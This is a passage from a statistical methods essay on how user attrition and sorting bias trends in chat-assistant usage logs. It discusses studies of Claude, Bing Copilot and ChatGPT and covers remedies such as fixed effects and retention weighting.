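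The loop can stop sorting from fading. Suppose the invented chat service adapts to the casual majority after month 2, and retention falls from 60% to 50% for work-oriented users and rises from 90% to 95% for casual ones. The average in month 3 is then 0.522 instead of 0.508. The change in the service raises the average without altering any user's preferences.

### Do people get better at using Claude?

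Sorting is also an alternative explanation for the finding that Claude users who signed up at least six months earlier have more successful conversations. In Anthropic's sample from 5 to 12 February 2026, these users were also 7 percentage points more likely than others to use Claude for work. For each additional year since sign-up, users' prompts took almost one more year of schooling to understand. The types of request whose users had the longest average tenure included AI research and startup fundraising, while those with the shortest included haikus, sports scores and food for a party.

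The gap in success between longer-term users and newcomers, as judged by Claude itself, was about 5 points overall, 3 within the same narrow task, and 4 with all of Anthropic's controls. These controls account for differences between tasks, but two people with the same task can still differ in how well they explain it, how quickly they spot a mistake, or how well Claude's way of answering suits them. If people who get good results stay longer, comparing them with newcomers on the same task will not remove these differences between people.

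Suppose everyone asks for the same thing. Half of new users succeed in 55% of conversations and the other half in 75%, so newcomers average 65%. If 30% of the first half and 70% of the second are still there after six months, the survivors average

0.30 × 0.55 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.69.

This 4-point gap arises without any learning, and controlling for the task could not reduce it. The assumed difference in retention is large, so sorting may well account for only part of Anthropic's gap. But early adopters may also have been better at this from the start, in which case sorting would explain less of the gap and learning would still explain none of it.

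The controls may also remove some real learning. People may learn with experience which tasks Claude handles well, or when to pick a stronger model, but a comparison within the same task and model leaves out that learning. The drop from 5 points to 3 may therefore not come entirely from removing bias.

Using Claude to judge conversations in which it was also the assistant adds another uncertainty. If experienced users state their aims more clearly, Claude may recognise success more easily in their conversations than in newcomers' conversations, even when the answers were equally useful. Users' own ratings, or a human check of both groups, would help settle this.

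Anthropic gives most of the relevant caveats: early adopters are self-selected, people who quit are missing from the data, and those who keep using Claude may have tasks to which it is particularly well suited. It says that the regressions rule out simple versions of the problem, such as long-standing users bringing different kinds of tasks, and it expects to separate learning from cohort effects and survivorship more cleanly over time. That assessment is fair, but the report's introduction goes further and says it presents evidence that long-standing users have developed better habits and strategies. The evidence is consistent with that claim, but also with cohort effects and survivorship.

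Sorting could also explain why personal use made up 44% of the newest users' conversations but 38% of conversations among people who had signed up a year earlier. Suppose Claude's users are of the same two types as in the invented service, at 0.30 and 0.60, and each user has the same number of conversations. The average would fall from 44% to 38% without anyone changing if 60% of the work-oriented users and 25% of the casual users remained after a year. These rates correspond to monthly retention of about 96% and 89%, a difference that few people would notice in a monthly report.

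Here the casual users would have to be the ones who leave, the opposite of what happens in the invented service. A sample of active users can't show which type leaves faster, because it includes no one who has left.

### Comparing first months

If the log goes back to sign-up, an analyst can check whether the users who stayed were different from the start. The analyst divides one cohort into users who are still active at a later date and users who have left, then compares how the two groups behaved in their first month. If the groups already differed then, staying longer can't have caused that difference.

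In the invented cohort, the average personal share rises from 0.450 in month 1 to 0.531 in month 4. The users who remain in month 4 already averaged 0.531 in month 1, so the entire rise comes from departures. In the version where everyone's share falls by 0.02 a month, the cohort's average still rises by 0.021 over the same period, which is the sum of +0.081 from departures and −0.060 from change within users.

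Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen (2009), in *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made*, made a similar comparison among Wikipedia's editors. The most committed editors, whom they call Wikipedians, did a significantly different amount of work from other editors on their first day. On many measures, Wikipedians started intensely, tailed off a little and then remained fairly active, rather than gradually becoming more involved.

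Wikipedians are defined as people who edit a lot, so a busy first day helps someone qualify as one. The definition therefore makes some difference between the groups inevitable, but it can hardly explain why the Wikipedians' activity did not grow afterwards. This result is about how much people edit. Panciera and colleagues also found that Wikipedians cited community norms more often to justify their edits, a habit people could plausibly pick up with experience.

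Anthropic could apply the same check to Claude by comparing the first-month success of people who signed up in August 2025 and were still active in February 2026 with that of people who signed up the same month but had left by then. Both groups would have used the same models, so improvements in Claude couldn't explain a difference. If those who stayed had scored several points higher, that would suggest that much of the advantage of long-standing users came from less successful users leaving. If the two groups had started with similar success, learning would become a more plausible explanation, but Anthropic would still need to rule out that people who signed up in August were more capable than later arrivals.

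Comparing the first months of users who left and users who stayed is more reliable when the departures come much later. A user who happens to get only poor answers in her first month may quit. The comparison would then count her as someone Claude serves badly, even though she might have done as well as anyone in month 2. Comparing users who left in month 6 with users who stayed longer reduces this problem, because by then luck in the first month mostly no longer affects who leaves.

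Similar behavior in the first months shows only that users who left and users who stayed were alike at the start. Some users may have changed later and left because of it. Comparing first months is best suited to finding lasting differences between people, the same differences that a user fixed effect removes from a regression.

### Comparing users who stayed equally long

Another check is to look for the trend within groups of users who end up staying on the site for equally long, as Barbosa and colleagues did for Reddit.

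Studies of single visits provide the clearest examples, since an answer late in a session is analogous to a month late in a user's lifetime. Alipourfard and colleagues examined answers on the question-and-answer platform Stack Exchange from August 2008 to September 2014. They ended a session when a user went more than 100 minutes between answers, and measured how often the asker accepted an answer as the best one. Later answers were more likely to be accepted when all sessions were pooled, but among sessions of equal length, each answer was less likely to be accepted than the one before.

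Longer sessions had higher acceptance rates throughout, and most sessions were short. About 7.2 million contained one answer, 2.6 million contained two and 1.3 million contained three. More than half of all first answers came from single-answer sessions, which had the lowest acceptance rate. These sessions are absent from the average at the second position, so the average rises even while people in the remaining sessions write answers that are less likely to be accepted.

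Lerman describes the same reversal on Facebook. Across all sessions, users seemed to spend more time on each item as a session went on, but within sessions of the same length, such as 30 minutes, they spent less and less. People with longer sessions viewed each item for longer, so the later minutes of the overall average no longer included the quick viewers, who had already left. A designer who relied on the overall trend might miss that people start to skim as they scroll, and think that the feed was holding their attention better.

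Lerman recommends shuffling the data to check whether such differences alone could produce a trend. On Stack Exchange, she shuffled the time intervals between each user's answers, which broke up some sessions and joined others. The upward trend over all sessions remained, so it didn't depend on what happened within real sessions. The trends among sessions of the same length largely disappeared, as expected if the original decline was real.

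For a user panel, the equivalent is to shuffle each user's values among the months in which that user was active. In the invented cohort whose members never change, the shuffle changes nothing, and the average still rises from 0.450 to 0.531. The result is harder to interpret when users do change. If everyone starts at the same level and drifts downwards, those who stay longest have the lowest lifetime averages, and the shuffle turns part of their drift into an apparent difference between people. The shuffle works well as a warning that sorting may be present, but it doesn't measure how much sorting there is.

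### When lifetime groups mislead

An analyst who groups users by their eventual lifetime is sorting their earlier behavior using information that nobody had at the time. This is a problem if what users do in a month affects whether they leave after it.

Suppose every user has an 80% chance of a good month each month, independent of all other months. Half of the users who have a bad month then leave, and nobody leaves after a good one. The share of active users having a good month stays at 80%, so the cohort's average is flat. If users who left are grouped by how long they stayed, however, each group's average is zero in its final month, because users leave only after a bad month.

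| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 2 months | 89% | 0% | – | – |
| Left after 3 months | 89% | 89% | 0% | – |
| Left after 4 months | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| All active users | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

When users are grouped by the month they left, everyone in a group has a bad last month, because only a bad month makes people leave. The group's earlier months are better than average, because it contains only people who didn't leave after them. Nobody's prospects have changed in this example, and the cohort's overall average correctly shows no decline. An analyst comparing months within each group might wrongly conclude that everyone's experience gets worse and that departures hide the decline in the overall average.

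On Stack Exchange, too, a decline appears only within groups. But acceptance there fell with each answer, even between the early answers of a five-answer session, while in the invented table it falls only at the end. The simple version of the problem therefore doesn't explain the Stack Exchange result. A bad spell that lasts several answers before the person gives up could produce a more gradual decline.

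An easy test is to drop each user's last month before leaving. In the table, this removes the apparent decline and leaves every group flat at 89%. If bad spells usually last two or three months, the analyst needs to drop that many. Another test is to plot the averages by months before departure. If they fall just before people leave, whether those people stayed for three months or thirty, the fall is more likely to be related to leaving than to tenure.

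Grouping users by lifetime has a limitation that tenure plots also have. In a two-year log, everyone with a recorded lifetime of at least 18 months signed up in the first six months, and these users may not be representative of people who joined later.

The same difficulty arises with any grouping that depends on the outcome. Alipourfard and colleagues found that on Stack Exchange, the chance of an answer being accepted rises with the number of answers a user has already written, but falls among users with equal reputation scores. They suggest that users who earned their reputation with fewer answers are better at answering. Stack Exchange awards reputation for accepted answers and votes, so a user who needed 500 answers to reach a given score was probably less good all along than one who needed 50, and the fall need not mean that practice makes people worse. Grouping users by their lifetime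 on a service can cause the same problem, because a long lifetime can be partly a result of the satisfaction or habits that the analyst is trying to measure.

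## Comparing each user with their own past

An analyst can subtract each user's earlier value from their later one, then average these changes. This removes the effect of lasting differences between people who leave and people who stay, because it excludes those who leave from both periods instead of counting them only in the first.

### From a subtraction to a regression

Suppose a user's personal share in any month has three parts:

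xᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ.

Here αᵢ is user i's own constant level, δₜ is a calendar term that is the same for everyone in month t, and εᵢₜ is whatever else moved that user's share that month. Subtracting month 1 from month 2 gives

xᵢ₂ − xᵢ₁ = (δ₂ − δ₁) + (εᵢ₂ − εᵢ₁).

The constant αᵢ has disappeared, so it no longer matters whether the user's level was 0.30 or 0.60, or why. Economists call this subtraction a first difference and αᵢ a user fixed effect.

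In the invented chat service, every stayer's personal share fell by 0.02 between month 1 and month 2. A regression of personal share on an indicator for month 2 gives the aggregate shift of 0.075, but adding a constant for each user changes the estimate to −0.02. Work-oriented users were four times as likely to leave as casual ones, but this affects only which users' constants are in the data, and those constants cancel when each user's two months are compared.

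With two months of data, this is the stayers' term from the earlier split. The regression is more useful for longer logs, in which few users are present throughout. It subtracts each user's average over their active months from each of their monthly values, then estimates the calendar terms from what remains.

Comparing each user with their own past also removes stable differences that nobody has measured. When Anthropic compared Claude users doing the same task, those users could still differ in skill. A within-user comparison avoids that problem as long as each user's skill is stable.

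### What staying can depend on

*Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models* (Verbeek and Nijman, 1992) works out when such an estimate remains valid even if users drop out. Staying can depend on αᵢ in any way. It can also be related to εᵢₜ if the relation is the same in every month in which the user appears, because it then cancels as αᵢ does. With two months, εᵢ₂ − εᵢ₁, the changing part of a user's behaviour, must average zero among those who stayed.

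Losing a programmer who never liked chatting with an assistant doesn't bias the estimate, but losing one whose work has just moved to another tool does, because his departure is related to a change in what he wanted from the service.

Many economists use another estimator, random effects, which draws on differences between people as well as changes within them. It is more precise, but it also requires that whether a person stays is unrelated to αᵢ. In one set of simulations, the chance of observing a person depended on their average circumstances over the whole period. The fixed-effects estimate was unbiased, while the random-effects estimate was off by about three quarters of the true value.

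Fixed effects also failed when the chance of observing people varied over time and was closely related to shocks in their behaviour. In one such setting, the estimate was 90% too low. Fixed effects therefore correct for only one kind of selection, though probably the most common kind in user logs.

### When users change by different amounts

The model assumes that δₜ is the same for everyone. Suppose instead that work-oriented users of the invented service rise by 0.10 and casual users do not change. The 750 stayers then rise by an average of

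(300 × 0.10 + 450 × 0) / 750 = 0.04,

while the original thousand, had they all stayed, would have risen by

(500 × 0.10 + 500 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.05.

The estimate of 0.04 is correct for the people who stayed. It is too low for the original population because users of the type that was changing left more often. Subtracting each user's past removes differences in level between the types, but not differences in how fast they change.

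The averages for the two populations can move in opposite directions. If work-oriented users rise by 0.10 and casual users fall by 0.08, the stayers' average falls by 0.008, but the average for the original thousand would have risen by 0.01. An analyst should therefore estimate the change separately for any groups that left at different rates. The choice of population makes little difference if the groups changed by similar amounts. Otherwise, reweighting the stayers can recover the 0.05, provided the log records whatever distinguishes the groups.

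### Practical faults and how to notice them

Users who appear in only one month contribute nothing to the estimate, because their constant fits their single value exactly. In the invented service, these are the 250 leavers and the 250 newcomers, or 40% of the 1,250 users. Statistical software may still report 2,000 observations, although only 1,500 affect the result. The analyst can check this by deleting the single-month users. The estimate will stay the same, and it describes only the 750 users who remain.

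Users who stay a long time can dominate an estimated trend. If the analyst fits a single straight-line slope to all users, with a separate intercept for each, a user observed for T consecutive months has a weight of T(T² − 1)/12. That is 0.5 for two months and 143 for twelve, so one person who stays a year counts as much as 286 people who stay two months.

Suppose 900 users stay for two months and rise by 0.02 a month, while 100 stay for a year and fall by 0.01 a month. The average user rises by 0.017 a month, but the regression gives a fall of 0.009. The analyst can detect this by fitting a slope for each user and averaging the slopes with equal weight. Slopes from two months are noisy, so this works best with many users. If the average and the regression have opposite signs, the difference needs an explanation.

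User constants also don't separate the effect of tenure from that of the calendar, because the two advance together for each person. If an analyst includes both trends, the software will usually drop one, sometimes with only a short warning, and the remaining coefficient is the sum of the two effects. A paper may therefore attribute the −0.02 to experience or to the calendar depending on which variable the software kept.

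Another fault arises when the analyst adds the previous month's share to the regression to test whether habits carry over from one month to the next. The economist Stephen Nickell described the resulting bias in 1981. If nothing carries over and each user's monthly shares vary independently around a fixed level, three months of data will give an estimated carry-over of about −0.5 instead of zero. A share that is high by chance in month 2 raises the change from month 1 and lowers the change to month 3, so rises appear to cause falls.

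Adding months of data reduces this bias, but adding users doesn't. When nothing carries over from one month to the next, the bias is −1 divided by the number of months that have a preceding month in the data, or about −0.09 with a full year. An estimate that rises steadily as the analyst adds months is a sign of this bias.

### Testing whether departures are selective

An analyst can partly check whether users' departures are related to changes in their preferences, but only with at least three months of data. In the two-month example, each user who leaves appears in only one month, so the log contains no evidence of how their preferences were changing.

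Suppose the log covers three months. From month 1 to month 2, the share of 600 users who are still there in month 3 rises by 0.02, while that of 150 users who leave after month 2 rises by 0.08. One test compares the estimate from users present throughout with the estimate from everybody. The first is 0.02, and the second is

(600 × 0.02 + 150 × 0.08) / 750 = 0.032.

If departures were unrelated to change, the two estimates would differ only by chance. Verbeek and Nijman show that, under the standard assumptions about the errors, the variance of the gap between the estimates is the difference between their variances. If the standard errors are 0.0050 and 0.0045, the standard error of the gap is √(0.0050² − 0.0045²), or about 0.0022. The gap of 0.012 is more than five times that, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

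Another test adds a variable describing each person's presence in the panel, which should have no effect if departures are not selective. Verbeek and Nijman suggest using the number of periods in which a person appears, whether they appear in every period, or whether they appeared in the previous one. They use these variables with random effects because user constants would absorb the first two, which never change for a given person.

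A variant that works with user constants uses an indicator for whether the user is present in the next month. In the example, the indicator's coefficient is −0.06, because users about to leave have risen by 0.06 more than the others. Its advantage is that it directly measures users' behaviour just before they leave.

These tests can easily miss a serious problem. In Verbeek and Nijman's main simulated case, the fixed-effects estimate from people present throughout was 78% too low. Their figures imply that, with 500 people and three periods, comparing the two fixed-effects estimates would detect the problem only about 22% of the time. Testing the added variables did hardly better than chance. With 5,000 people, the comparison would detect the problem about 96% of the time, so the results are less discouraging for a large service.

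But even a huge log can't show a change that happens after a user's last message. If a man loses interest in work topics over a weekend and never returns, his record up to Friday looks like anyone else's. Comparing the estimates also fails when both have the same bias. And a gap between them doesn't show whether users left because they were changing, or belonged to a group that was changing faster and left for other reasons. In either case, the estimate for users who stayed would be a poor guide to those who left.

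### Lasting change and fluctuation

Suppose a user's personal share goes from 0.30 in one month to 0.50 in the next. She may have found a new use for the assistant, or she may have had a week off. Two months of data aren't enough to tell which, but a third can help. If the change is lasting, the best guess for the third month is 0.50. If she has a stable level and both months were temporary departures from it, the best guess is their average, 0.40.

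Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, apply this reasoning to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They used panels in which the same people answered the same questions three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. For each question, they predicted the third answer from the first two:

expected y₃ = c + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁].

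The constant c is the same for everyone, and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The main parameter is φ, the relative weight of the more recent answer. If people have settled dispositions, the two earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update their views and keep the new ones, φ moves towards 1.

Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour. For 75 of them, about 40%, the data favoured a model with φ fixed at 0.5, so they found no evidence of lasting change. Across all 183 measures, most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

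One question asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all these changes were temporary, about 129 people would have kept their new answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that there is evidence of lasting change for only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

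That calculation probably undercounts the people who truly changed. If all of them kept their new answer, and half of the others who switched also kept theirs, it would take 37 true changers to reach 147. That is 1.6% of the sample, far below the 11% who gave a different answer the second time. An analyst would overstate lasting change in the same way by counting every user whose behaviour differed between two months as having changed.

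Answers to all six questions on gay rights did show evidence of lasting change, at a time when leading politicians were changing their positions. Lasting changes were also more common when something outside the person supported them, such as a church or political party the person had joined. If habits on a chat service work similarly, a user who connects the assistant to her work calendar may be more likely to keep her new habits than one who only tries it for planning.

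The highest φ, however, was for confidence in the people running the executive branch. It was 0.95 in the 2008 to 2012 panel but only 0.57 in the 2010 to 2014 panel. The president changed between the first two interviews of the earlier panel, so people may have been judging a different government by the same standards. A log is ambiguous in the same way when a new model replaces an old one.

The method also misses any change common to all users, because such a change goes into c and leaves φ unaffected. If all users of the invented service fluctuated around their own levels and those levels fell by 0.02 a month, φ would be 0.5, which would suggest that nobody was changing. The calendar terms in a fixed-effects regression would show the fall.

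A fixed-effects regression has the opposite weakness. If half the users permanently rose by 0.10 and the other half permanently fell by 0.10, the average change would be zero, but φ would be close to 1. An analyst needs both methods to conclude that users are stable.

Random measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5 because it looks the same as temporary change, which is a particular concern for users with few messages. φ also depends on the spacing of the observations. Planning a wedding may look like a lasting change over three months but a passing phase over three years.

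*Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) makes a related objection to the research on attitudes. It draws on six long-running panels and attributes the finding that attitudes are stable to the use of short panels, noting growing evidence that people change after major life transitions. Four years may contain too few marriages, births and career changes for these effects to show up in the data.

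With a year of monthly data, an analyst can correlate users' shares in one month with the same users' shares in later months. If users only fluctuate from month to month around a settled level, the correlation between months 1 and 12 will be about as high as that between months 1 and 2. If lasting changes accumulate, the correlation will keep falling as the interval grows. If changes last a few months and then fade, it will fall at first and then level off.

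### New users of Bing Copilot

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed the same people on Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general-purpose chat assistant, using data from January to September 2024. To find new users, they excluded everyone who had a conversation in the first three months. They sampled 11,905 of the remaining users, about 250 for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and another group with 50 or more. They also took a separate random sample of about 1,000 conversations a day from all the new users to track how use changed from April to September.

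In the daily samples, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of conversations in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The average length of users' sentences, a proxy for complexity, rose by about half.

To measure change within users, Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first with the last. Sentence length rose by only 6–10%, and the share of conversations with a completed task rose by 0–2%. They estimated that the population changes were about three times as large as the changes within users. Some trends ran in opposite directions, such as the number of messages per conversation, which rose in the daily samples but fell among users with 11 to 25 active days.

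The Copilot study attributes most of the population trends to later arrivals with different habits. Among people active for only one to four days, those who joined later in the period resembled the later population more closely. These people had little time to change, so this is good evidence that newcomers differed. Changes to Copilot may also have led newcomers to use it differently, but those changes would probably have affected existing users too.

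This design handles departures better than requiring users to stay until the end. Someone who quits in May still has a first and last quarter of activity, and each person contributes one difference however long they stayed, so long-term users can't dominate the result. But the comparison leaves out people with fewer than four active days, and the last quarter for those who quit may include the loss of interest that led them to leave.

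The ratio of three probably overstates the contrast, because the two comparisons cover different lengths of time. The population figures span six months, but a person with four active days may have used Copilot for only a week. Hicke and Tomlinson also ignored everything after a user's fiftieth active day, so they followed a daily user for only about seven weeks. A slow change within users would look small over such short periods. Restricting both comparisons to people whose first and last quarters were several months apart would show how much this matters.

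The measure of task completion is also weak. Two human annotators agreed on only 62% of conversations in a validation sample. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat it as a measure of how concrete the user's task was. They also acknowledge that changes in individual users may cancel out in the average, which φ could reveal.

The Copilot result differs from the ChatGPT result, in which most of the shift towards non-work messages occurred within sign-up cohorts. Both can be true, because the services, periods and measures all differ, and the ChatGPT cohorts may have changed partly because some users left. But the Copilot study makes it harder to assume that a rise within a cohort comes mostly from individuals changing their habits.

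Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat, the public collection of conversations, using scrambled internet addresses in place of accounts. After removing suspicious addresses, they had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. With so few conversations per address, and with people changing and sharing networks, most of the data can't be used to compare anyone with their own past. Hicke and Tomlinson rightly treat the user-level results with caution.

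### Programmers who kept using an assistant

*Evolving with AI* (2026) instead keeps the composition of each group fixed, so departures can't produce a trend. It uses two years of logs from JetBrains' programming software to compare 400 devices that used the company's AI assistant at least once every month from April to October 2024 with 400 that never used it.

But a requirement of this kind can select unusual people. In the invented cohort where 60% of work-oriented users and 90% of casual users stay each month, only 23 of the 500 work-oriented users would be active for seven months in a row, compared with 266 of the casual ones. Any finding would be mostly about casual users. Similarly, changes among the 400 JetBrains devices may not resemble those among people who tried the assistant and gave it up. (A device may also have more than one user.)

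The comparison group is a strength because, if both groups changed by the same amount, something other than the assistant would be the more likely cause.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Which users are selected at the start can matter as much as which users leave later. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied whether people's conversations with the assistant became more emotional over time. They focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud.

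Phang and colleagues added a person to their group once that person ranked among the top 1,000 users by number of voice messages on any single day, and the person then stayed in the group for the rest of the study. They included only people with more than 80% of their conversations in English, which left about 6,000 users, and followed them for up to three months from late 2024. A language model checked each voice conversation for signs such as the user seeking support or the assistant using a pet name.

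Phang and colleagues calculated the daily share of each user's conversations that contained each sign, then fitted a straight line to those shares over time. They included only people with at least 14 days of use, roughly half the group. Most slopes were flat or falling, but a small number of users had rising ones. The researchers conclude that users didn't shift significantly, apart from a small subset who changed in both directions.

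How people entered the group could by itself produce falling slopes. Suppose a man's conversations are emotional 10% of the time on ordinary days and 30% of the time on unusually heavy ones. He enters on a heavy day and then has 13 ordinary ones. If the line is fitted to data that include the day he entered, it falls by about 7 percentage points over the two weeks, although his habits haven't changed. This is regression to the mean, as with the "heavily personal" users of the invented service.

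Phang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may bias the results, because they observed people only after their use had become heavy. The selection could also hide real growth in reliance on the assistant, because the study would exclude any increase that came before a user reached the top 1,000.

Rising slopes can also be due to chance. Suppose people have three conversations a day, each with a 10% chance of showing a given sign. The fitted change over 14 days of use then has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so roughly one person in six would appear to rise by more than that even if nobody changed. Longer records reduce the noise, but if you sort thousands of users by slope, some at one end will always appear to be rising.

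A simple check is to fit each user's slope twice, once on odd days and once on even days. If the users who rise on odd days also tend to rise on even days, at least some of the change is real. The analysis covered only voice, so another useful check is whether users moved emotional conversations from voice to text. The study is decent evidence against a large general rise among people who were already heavy users, but much weaker evidence about how people became heavy users or about the small group whose slopes rose.

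### A change within users still needs a cause

Even a perfect measurement of change within users wouldn't show that the service caused it. Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the rising users were responding to the model or to events in their lives. User constants remove whatever stays the same about a person, but a divorce, a new job or the start of term changes the person and their conversations at the same time.

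*Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment on personalised language models, illustrates the difficulty. Over successive sessions, participants found the chatbot more competent and more useful, and felt closer to it. These changes were similar in all the experimental groups, but an analyst with data only from people using a personalised model might have attributed them to the personalisation. Repeated use of any chatbot could have caused the changes, or participants may have become more comfortable with the study itself.

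To tell such explanations apart, an analyst needs a comparison group that was not exposed to the suspected cause. Phang and colleagues' randomised trial compared versions of ChatGPT but had no group that went without a chatbot. After four weeks, its 981 participants were on average less lonely and socialised less, but we can't tell from the trial whether either change would have happened anyway.

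*Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a control group from the change in the group of interest. This removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as the season, but it assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Assigning people to the groups at random makes that assumption much safer. If the invented service withheld a new feature from a random half of its users and the measure fell by 0.02 in both halves, the feature probably didn't cause the fall.

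## Reweighting the users who remain

If work-oriented users of the invented service become more personal by 0.10 and casual users don't change, the average rises by 0.04 among the users who stay, but it would have risen by 0.05 among the original thousand. An analyst can recover the 0.05 by giving more weight to the remaining users of the kind that left more often.

Retention weights apply only to users who stayed, and let them stand in for similar users who left. Analysts call this reweighting, but they also use the word for fixed-mix weighting, a simpler procedure that gives every month the same mix of user groups. Fixed-mix weighting compares everyone active in each month and doesn't require records of individual users.

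### Holding the mix of users fixed

Demographers call fixed-mix weighting direct standardisation, and use it to compare death rates between populations of different ages. The analyst chooses a standard mix of groups, then combines the groups' averages in the same proportions every month:

standardised average in month t = s₁x̄₁ₜ + s₂x̄₂ₜ + …

Here s₁ is the first group's share of the standard mix and x̄₁ₜ is its average in month t.

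In the original example, where every stayer's personal share fell by 0.02, the natural standard is month 1's mix of half work-oriented and half casual users. Without the newcomers, the two groups averaged 0.28 and 0.58 in month 2. The standardised average is therefore 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.43, 0.02 below month 1's 0.45. The unweighted average for the same 750 people is 0.46.

The newcomers are harder to assign to a group. If they are counted as casual, the change in the standardised average again has the wrong sign. The average rises by 0.005 with month 1's mix as the standard and by 0.015 with month 2's. No choice of mix can correct this, because the casual group then contains two different kinds of user.

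If the analyst puts newcomers in their own group, that group has zero weight in month 1's mix, so the resulting change of −0.02 excludes them. If she uses month 2's mix instead, she needs a month 1 average for the newcomers, who weren't there in month 1. She can only report the −0.02 for the groups present in both months and describe the newcomers separately.

Grouping everyone by a trait recorded at sign-up, such as occupation, sometimes helps. If most newcomers are students and month 1 already had some students, the analyst can compare students with students. But if month 1 had only five students, the result would depend heavily on those five people.

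Coarse groups can also give misleading results when no new users join. Suppose the 500 work-oriented users are 250 programmers with a personal share of 0.20 and 250 office workers with a share of 0.40. If 100 programmers and 200 office workers stay, the group's average rises from 0.30 to 0.33 although no user's share has changed. This raises the standardised average for the whole service by 0.017.

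Groups based on users' current behaviour cause the opposite error. Suppose 100 work-oriented users really change from 0.30 to 0.60, and the analyst then reclassifies them as casual. The plain average rises from 0.45 to 0.48, but restoring the half-and-half mix brings it back to 0.45 and hides the change. Analysts should therefore group users by something recorded before the change, such as country at sign-up or behaviour in the first month.

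Fixed-mix weighting works with repeated independent samples, as long as each record includes the user's group. Its main limitation is that the number of groups grows quickly with the number of traits. Ten yes-or-no traits define 1,024 groups, more than the invented service has users, so an analyst who wants to account for many traits at once needs a model.

### Computing retention weights

*Analysis of Semiparametric Regression Models for Repeated Outcomes* (1995), by James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao, developed this kind of weighting for repeated measurements with missing data. If 60% of a certain kind of user stayed, each one who stayed counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, users of that kind.

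The analyst first models the probability of staying from one month to the next. She makes a table with one row per user for each month in which the user had not yet left. She then fits a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, that uses everything recorded up to that month to predict whether the user will be present in the next. *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models* (2025) describes this pooled regression, and gives a Cox model from survival analysis as an alternative.

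The history should include recent behaviour as well as traits at sign-up. In *An Analysis of Sample Attrition in Panel Data*, Fitzgerald, Gottschalk and Moffitt (1998) found that men were more likely to leave the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, after a drop in earnings, the end of a marriage or a move. *Understanding the Mechanism of Panel Attrition* criticises research on panel surveys for relying on what people reported in their first interview and ignoring such events. For a chat service, useful predictors might include the last month's messages, the recent change in personal share and the number of days since the last visit.

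The analyst then multiplies the monthly probabilities. Suppose a work-oriented user had a 60% chance of staying until month 2. Her messages then halved, and users like that have a 50% chance of staying from month 2 to month 3. Her probability of remaining in month 3 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, so her weight is 1/0.30 = 3.33. A similar user whose activity didn't drop has an 80% chance of staying from month 2 to month 3, so her weight is 1/(0.6 × 0.8) = 2.08. This calculation treats departure as permanent, so the analyst must either count people who return as gone from their first absence or model each month's presence separately.

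With wᵢ for each weight, the weighted within-user change from month 1 to month t is

Σ wᵢ(xᵢₜ − xᵢ₁) / Σ wᵢ,

summed over the users present in both months. In the two-month example, the 300 work-oriented stayers each have a weight of 1/0.6 and the 450 casual ones a weight of 1/0.9. They stand in for 500 users of each type, so the weighted change is

(500 × 0.10 + 500 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.05.

Many studies stabilise the weights by multiplying each one by the overall probability of staying, here 0.75. The weights become 1.25 and 0.83, with an average of 1, which makes unusual values easier to spot. The estimate is still 0.05, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't affect it.

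Some software instead multiplies each weight by the probability of staying given a few chosen traits. If user type is one of them, every weight in the example becomes 1 (0.6/0.6 or 0.9/0.9), and the estimate returns to 0.04. These weights are suitable only when the later analysis includes the same traits, as *Inverse Probability Weighting for Recurrent Event Models* requires.

The analyst can get standard errors from the bootstrap, which repeats the whole calculation, including fitting the retention model, on many random resamples of users. *Inverse probability weighted M-estimators for sample selection, attrition and stratification* (Wooldridge, 2002) shows that weighting by estimated probabilities gives a more precise result than weighting by the true ones. Suppose the true chance of staying is 0.60 but 310 of 500 users happen to stay. Weighting them by 1/0.60 makes them represent about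 517 people, while using the estimated 0.62 makes them represent exactly 500.

Wooldridge also warns that weighting isn't always better, because unweighted estimates sometimes need weaker assumptions. For example, if leaving depends only on occupation, an analyst can report the change for each occupation without weights. She can do this even if the service only asked about occupation in month 2, which would prevent her from using it to model who left.

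### How far weights can move an estimate

Weights make no difference if everybody would have changed by the same amount, however much leavers and stayers differ in other ways. With Δ for each user's change, p for the probability of staying and p̄ for its average, the unweighted estimate differs from the weighted one by

Cov(Δ, p) / p̄,

calculated over the original users. This is the earlier rule for survivors, with the change in place of the level. In the example, the covariance is −0.0075, and dividing it by 0.75 gives the gap of −0.01 between 0.04 and 0.05.

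The gap is at most SD(Δ) × SD(p) / p̄. A model that barely predicts who leaves gives everyone nearly the same p, so its weights will usually have little effect. Such weak prediction could mean that departures were mostly random, or that the log doesn't contain what caused them.

### What the weights assume

Retention weights assume that departure is ignorable, meaning that among users with the same recorded history, leaving is unrelated to the change that would have been observed if they had stayed. Fitzgerald and colleagues call this "selection on observables". They stress that the history can include earlier values of the outcome, so the assumption allows departure to depend on users' past preferences and on how they had been changing.

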